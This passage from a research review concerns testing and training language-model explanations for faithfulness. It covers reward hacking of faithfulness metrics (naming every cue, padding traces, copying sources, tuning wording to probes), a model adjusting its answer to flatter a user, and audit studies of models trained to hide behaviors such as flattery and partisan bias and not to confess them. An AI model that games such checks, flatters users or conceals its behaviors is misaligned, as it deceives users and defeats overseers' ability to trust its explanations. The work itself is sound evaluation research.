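2. Have the solver answer both versions.
3. Give a predictor the original question with the solver's trace and answer, and ask what the solver answered to the second version. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
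4. Have an untrained copy of the solver rewrite each unfaithful trace, up to ten times, until the predictor gets it right. In the hint setting, the rewritten trace states outright that the cue influenced the answer.
5. Train the solver to produce the faithful traces and avoid the unfaithful ones. Traces that corrected or spoiled the predictor's forecast get extra weight.

For the hint setting, Hase and Potts report the G-mean, √(*h*(1 − *a*)), where *h* is the share of influenced answers that the predictor classifies as influenced, and *a* is the share of other answers that it wrongly classifies as influenced.

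With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On pairs of sentences, the predictor detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, the user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. In the original trace, the model noted her opinion but justified its answer only by calling the act minor. The trained model wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would have answered yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

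The improvement extended to cues that the models had not seen in training. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the G-mean on such cues rose from 35% to 70%. A smaller model trained on general exam questions also improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions. But the method hardly worked for cues that point away from an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Even training on these cues raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57%.

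### Thirty-five points and two points

Karvonen and colleagues cite this study as a warning that results on hints may overstate general performance, because the method gained 35 points with hints and only 2 on more general questions. Both figures are in the paper's abstract, but they are less comparable than they look because the first is a gain in G-mean and the second is a gain in the predictor's accuracy. They also come from separately trained models, so no single model did well on one test and badly on the other, though Hase and Potts report seeing no transfer between the two settings.

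Even the 2-point figure overstates the general result. On two of the four sets of questions, the predictor improved just as much when it saw only the solver's answer, so the improvement came from the answers becoming more predictable rather than the traces becoming more informative. On the other two sets, the trace's advantage over the answer alone grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3.0 on the other. Accuracy fell slightly on general exam questions.

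Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They moved the cue to the second version, so the trace had to describe how the model would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. The model learned to mention one of the training cues, apparently at random, which was useless if the second version contained a different one. It could not determine which features it was supposed to explain, and an explainer of ordinary questions nearly always has the same problem.

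A model that both answers and explains can also earn the reward by changing its answers. Hase and Potts point out that giving helpful traces extra weight can make the model follow cues more often, because a trace can correct the predictor mainly when a cue has changed the answer. They chose a weight that kept cues influencing answers at a roughly constant rate. An explainer that doesn't share parameters with the solver can't earn reward this way.

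### Rewarding a mention exactly when the answer changes

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses its definition of faithfulness as the reward. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an inserted factor that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The score for a whole dataset is the correlation between a factor's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation.

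The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on one of two kinds of insertion, either a random word or someone's opinion favoring a wrong answer. The model wrote 16 explanations for each fixed answer, and reinforcement learning made explanations like the rewarded ones more likely. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn 0.5 on average and have a correlation of zero.

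This table gives the correlation before and after training:

| Model and training insertions | Same kind of insertion | Other kind of insertion | Same kind, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | 0.04 → 0.06 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.05 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

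The gains on familiar tests are large, but only one of the four models kept its full gain on new datasets. Almost nothing carried over to the other kind of insertion, except for Llama's 0.18. The paper's discussion attributes this exception to training on random words and testing on opinions, and treats it as a sign that the model learned an abstract rule, but the results table lists training on opinions and testing on random words. The discussion's reasoning is that random words can't be learned as a fixed phrase, which doesn't apply to a model trained on opinions.

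Detecting an influence and mentioning it were also separate skills. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, Qwen's replies correlated with the truth at 0.55, but the trained models still left the influences out of their explanations. Training on explanations modestly improved the yes-or-no replies. The study didn't use predictors or compare the results with activations, so it isn't known whether the gains extend to those tests.

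Another problem is that the researchers used only the original model to label which insertions changed the answer, and didn't measure how much the model's answers changed during training. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from answers that drifted towards those labels.

An explanation can also mention an inserted word without letting the reader know that the word changed the answer. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting "tutorially" into one option changed Llama's answer. After training, Llama explained that Remy wouldn't worry about whether the directions were "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the word.

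### Passing without being right

The easiest way to pass a test that counts only omissions is to name every feature that might matter. Karvonen and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B to write full explanations of its behavior. Before training, its explanations for exam questions with hints credited the hint in 9% of cases where it mattered and 1% where it didn't. After training, the rates were 59% and 58%. A test that used only influential hints would have shown a large improvement, although the explanations had become less informative.

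Longer text creates the same opportunity. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewritten traces, the average trace grew from 137 to 187 words, and the G-mean on unfamiliar cues leveled off at about 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting. Similarly, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models trained to answer from source documents satisfy rewards for staying true to the sources by copying from them, and that common defenses only move the problem elsewhere.

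A simulatability reward favors confident, specific rules. In an invented example, a weak predictor forecasts 60 of 100 exam answers correctly, and the explainer's account is that the solver always picks the substance that releases the most ions. If that rule is right 75 times, following it would raise the weak predictor's score by 15 points but lower the score of a strong predictor that was already right 85 times by 10. Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations likewise helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones. The explainer can produce such explanations without intending to mislead, because the reward favors whatever improves the training predictor's forecasts on average.

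An explainer can also learn to match its wording to a readout. If the reward depends on a probe for the ion count, the explainer can earn the reward by writing about ions whenever the probe detects a count, even if the solver just followed the professor. The probe may also be detecting the text of the account itself. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a model that decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. At the end of the trace, a probe for the reason to speak agreed better with the reason the model had written than with the correct one. The agreement was largely absent before the trace began. By the end, the activations also contained the written text, so the probe may only have recovered that text.

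Mendi and Bent also tried rewarding a trace intervention, giving a correct decision a 30% bonus if cutting the trace short would have changed it. A model could earn this bonus by relying on the presence of a trace and ignoring its content. In a control, replacing the deleted part with neutral filler of the same length changed more decisions than deleting it did. The training didn't increase the quantity it rewarded, and runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards did. A developer comparing two rewards should therefore train several explainers with each.

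### Defenses

The best-supported defense is to keep a whole kind of test out of training. Testing on new questions of a kind already used in training isn't enough. With Llama and random words, that would have given a correlation of 0.54, while a test with opinions gave 0.06. A developer who trains on planted hints could reserve planted errors in the trace, or predictions about pairs of real records, for testing.

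Agreement among different measures is also reassuring. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model that was supposed to repair code learned to pass the visible tests with a lookup table of expected results. Training for faithfulness didn't stop this, but the shortcut now appeared in the trace. Separate measures of how much the answer depended on the trace also supported the conclusion that the trace had become more faithful.

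A held-out test loses its value if developers use it to choose between explainers. Suppose they try 20 equally good explainers, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest score will then be almost 6 points too high on average. At least one test should therefore stay unused until the choice is final.

Testing with predictors stronger than the one used in training is an easy way to expose confident but false rules. Hase and Potts's scores appear to come from the same predictors that supplied the reward, so testing with a stronger one would be a useful check on their results. The tester should report the gain for each predictor separately, because an average could hide a loss for the strong ones.

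Penalizing false mentions keeps an explainer from scoring well by naming every cue, but it may still score well by naming none. Hase and Potts's training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer to exam questions 35% of the time, so a model that never mentioned them would be right in 65% of cases. Balancing the data, as the July 2026 study did, removes that advantage. The G-mean is zero for an explainer that always or never mentions the cue, but guessing can still raise it. For Karvonen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, it would have risen from √(0.09 × 0.99) = 0.30 to √(0.59 × 0.42) = 0.50, while the difference *h* − *a* fell from 0.08 to 0.01. A tester should therefore report both the detection rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *a*. Hase and Potts's gain on pairs of sentences easily passes this check, since the detection rate rose by 75 points with few false alarms.

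These penalties can also make accounts less useful. In the July 2026 study, explanations became shorter after training, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers warn that such explanations may leave out context a reviewer needs.

Developers should also keep some readouts out of the reward. Mendi and Bent never trained on their probes, so they could still use them to detect when an explanation had improved only in its wording. A held-back readout should differ in kind from the ones used in training. If the reward includes a probe for ion counts, a sparse autoencoder feature for ions from the same layer will probably agree with it and add little. A patching experiment would be better because it tests whether the answer depends on the count. Developers should also find out which readouts and tests were used to train the model the explainer was built from, since the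 explainer may have inherited what that model learned.

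## Measuring the tests' own error rates and stating confidence

A test may fail to separate true accounts from false ones even if developers keep it out of training. To check this, the tester needs planted solvers. Developers have installed part of what drives these solvers' answers, so they know which accounts are true. The tester runs the test on true and false accounts of a planted solver and records how often each kind passes.

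### Solvers with preferences set in advance

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary agents. An agent called Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the agent took the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per agent but not the weights.

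The models learned the intended weights only approximately. Plunkett and colleagues used new choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using, and these estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers therefore compared the models' accounts with the estimated weights, since an account that matched the intended weights could still be wrong about the model.

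When the researchers asked how heavily each attribute counted, the models' answers correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 and 0.50. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

The same training also helped with preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new agents, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense does help here. The assumption that most people want a larger condo will often lead a model to the right answer about its own choices.

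False accounts are easy to produce for solvers like these. A tester could reverse the sign of one weight in a correct account and check whether the account still passes. Trying smaller changes would show how large an error has to be before the test detects it.

### Networks built from known programs

Fine-tuning a solver on choices determines what it chooses, but not how it computes the choice. For claims about internal steps, the tester needs a network whose whole computation is known. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, for example, so a method could do well on them and fail on a trained network.

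Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to carry out known programs. They used interchange interventions as a training signal, requiring that if swapping a variable changes the program's output, swapping the matching part of the network changes the network's output in the same way. Even if every matched part behaved correctly, parts of the network that matched nothing in the program could still affect the output, so the researchers also penalized the network whenever a swap in an unmatched part changed the output. Interchange-intervention accuracy can miss the same problem, so a tester who uses it to score an account should also try swaps in places the account doesn't mention.

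The researchers used 16 of these networks to compare five automatic methods for finding the parts of a network that perform a task. ACDC clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components, a comparison earlier work had left unclear. But each network is small and does a single task, so the results are more useful for ranking methods than for estimating their error rates on a large solver.

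### Seven metrics on edited models

To compare metrics for prose accounts, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited a model's knowledge in two ways that lead to the same answer for different reasons. For example, one edit makes Berlin the capital of France and the other makes London the capital. Both edited models should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the account "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is accurate only for the first. In the main experiments, they made the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt and wrote the accounts themselves.

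They call the score for a metric *F* its diagnosticity:

*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*F*(true account) > *F*(false account)],

summed over *n* pairs of accounts. A metric that ranked the pairs at random would score 0.5. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
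| Cut the trace short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Replace the trace with filler | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrase the trace | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP on the trace | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

No metric beat chance on every task and model. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, with scores significantly above 0.5 in five of eight comparisons, but its best score was only 0.61. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no metric was clearly better than chance. The filler test ranked 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen and 28% for Gemma, so a tester can't assume an error rate measured on one solver holds for another.

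The insertion test and simulatability scored between 0 and 0.08, far below chance, because they rarely distinguish two accounts, not because they score false ones higher. Yes-or-no metrics usually give both accounts the same result, and the formula counts such a tie as a miss. The yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008 on Qwen's fact-checking pairs, compared with 0.82 for the graded version.

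Some of the edits also failed. A successful edit should make the model assign a higher probability to the true account than to the false one, but on a set of analogy questions this happened less than half the time. A low score on those questions may be caused by the planted solver rather than the metric.

### A metric that points the wrong way

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared metrics with human judgments of whether individual traces were faithful. One metric deletes each step of a trace in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. A larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful trace. The metric's AUROC on 633 traces was 0.349, so when a faithful trace was compared with an unfaithful one, the unfaithful one usually scored higher.

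Their explanation is that a model can work out a deleted step again if it actually solved the problem, but not if it was justifying an answer it couldn't reach. On traces with wrong answers, none of the four kinds of automatic metric did detectably better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the traces, did better, with an AUROC of 0.679 on wrong answers and 0.830 on right ones.

Human labels are a doubtful standard, because Jacovi and Goldberg warned that people can't judge fidelity by reading. The people labelling these traces may also have been influenced by whether the answer was right, since calling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful gives an AUROC of 0.696. But the deletion metric also did worse than chance in a comparison that used no human labels, on traces that didn't mention the hint that had turned a wrong answer into a right one (0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251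 for a Qwen model). Angdembay and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't fully independent, because the traces they counted as genuine came from problems the model could already solve.

Training a model to score higher on one faithfulness metric also does not always raise its score on others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on one metric at a time and measured the others. Among four metrics that corrupt the trace in different ways, training on one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second set, where 36 would be expected if gains and losses were equally likely. Training on the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues raised scores on the other metrics more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons.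 These results show that the metrics overlap, but not that any of them measures faithfulness correctly. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 admission that it had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

### Models with hidden behaviors

Another kind of planted solver tests whether an investigation can find a cause that nobody has named in advance. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained these versions not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

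With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the solver to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Steering the solver's activations towards honesty instead lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

These figures measure detection but not false alarms, since nine wrong guesses do not lower the score. A tester who wants both error rates would also need to test models without a planted behavior and count how often the agent reports one anyway.

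### Whether planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

In AuditBench, success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession, but 22.2% for models that learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by planting three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, in models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An agent using activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average, but in only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's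 original preference training, which is probably the closest method to how an unplanned quirk would arise. When a different model learned the quirk from a planted model's answers, the rate averaged 16.3%. One possible reason is that the usual training texts have an odd style that leaves traces a tool can detect, while a planted model's answers don't.

Angdembay and colleagues found a similar problem with artificial unfaithfulness. They told seven models to justify a given answer, and classifiers trained on activations could recognize the resulting traces in every model. But on traces that people had labelled unfaithful, such classifiers did no better than chance in the two models tested. Classifiers trained on traces with an unmentioned hint transferred somewhat better, but only for some combinations of model and questions.

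Planted solvers therefore probably make tests look better than they are. That would also fit the finding that activation readers fail on the natural behaviors collected by Karvonen and colleagues. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a planted model shows the intended behavior, keeps its general abilities, and has text and activations that look natural on ordinary prompts. A tester should also plant the same cause in several ways and report the error rate for each method separately, because an average could hide a method on which the test fails.

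### From error rates to confidence

Suppose a tester finds that 90% of faithful explainers pass a test and 40% of unfaithful ones do. (These figures are invented, and "faithful" needs a threshold set beforehand, such as naming the planted cause in at least 95% of accounts.) The strength of the evidence from one pass is the likelihood ratio:

0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25.

A pass multiplies the odds that the explainer is faithful by 2.25. For a reviewer who began at 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 2.25, a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%. A reviewer who began at 20% reaches only 36%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.60, or one sixth, which lowers 50% to 14%. A failure on this test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass.

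| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief that began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.25 | 69% |
| Passes on two tests with unrelated errors | 5.06 | 84% |
| Passes on two tests that always fail together | 2.25 | 69% |
| One pass after training has raised the false-pass rate to 85% | 1.06 | 51% |

Most pairs of tests fall between the second and third rows. The tester can find out where by counting how many planted explainers pass both tests. If 85% of the faithful explainers and 30% of the unfaithful ones pass both, the ratio for two passes is 2.83 and the belief rises to 74%.

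The error rates are also uncertain. If the 40% came from 8 passes among 20 unfaithful explainers, its 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so the probability that an explainer is faithful after it passes once could be from about 60% to 80%. Planted solvers can also help calibrate an explainer's stated confidence. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose the sampling temperature at which agreement among an activation oracle's answers best matched its accuracy.

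### How many cases to test

If an explainer fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, with 95% confidence, is the *p* for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If 300 cases produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures. One failure in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%.

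The bound holds only for cases drawn at random from the same source as those tested. It also assumes that the cases are independent, so 300 variants of three exam questions may provide little more evidence than three cases. Grading errors weaken the bound further. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.25% after 300 cases with no recorded failures.

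Random sampling is a poor way to test rare, high-stakes cases. If a solver follows a hidden instruction on one question in 1,000, a random sample of 300 questions has only a 26% chance of including such a question, and collecting 300 of them would take about 300,000 draws. The tester should instead write 300 questions that trigger the instruction and check whether the account reports it each time. If it does, the upper bound on the failure rate for questions of that kind is 1%, but the test doesn't measure how often they occur.

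The tester has to know or guess the trigger to choose such inputs. One AuditBench behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and the agent rarely found it through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

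### A reporting template

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends that researchers spend less effort on finding one universal faithfulness score and more on working out what each metric measures and where it fails. A tester can support this by reporting every test in the same format. The table applies such a format to the invented exam case, assuming that the developer used none of the four tests to train or choose the explainer but doesn't know whether the explainer's base model had been trained on planted hints.

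| | Delete the note | Swap the ion counts in the trace | Predict new answers | Remove the note's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim tested** | Nothing but the chemistry mattered | The written ion counts decided the answer | The account fits the solver's other answers | The note had no influence inside the solver |
| **Access** | Questions and answers | Editable trace | Questions and answers | Weights and activations |
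| **Control** | None yet; needs a neutral note of the same length | Continue from the original sentence | Predict without the account; no borrowed account yet | Remove a direction fitted to scrambled labels |
| **Sample** | 20 runs per version | 20 runs per version | 100 variants, 40 with the note against the ion count | 100 runs per edit |
| **Result** | B falls from 18 runs to 6 | B in 18 runs, against 19 in the control | Correct predictions fall from 70 to 64; where note and ion count conflict, from 22 to 14 | B falls 8 points more than in the control, ±13 |
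| **Conclusion** | The account omits a large influence | Not established; the solver may have restored the step or reached B another way | No gain found; the account probably misleads where the two conflict | Not established |
| **Training exposure** | Possible, through the original model | None known | None known | None known |

The tester shouldn't count the results in the first and third columns as two independent failures, because the omitted note caused both. The tester also can't attach a probability to any of these conclusions without first running the same tests on planted solvers.
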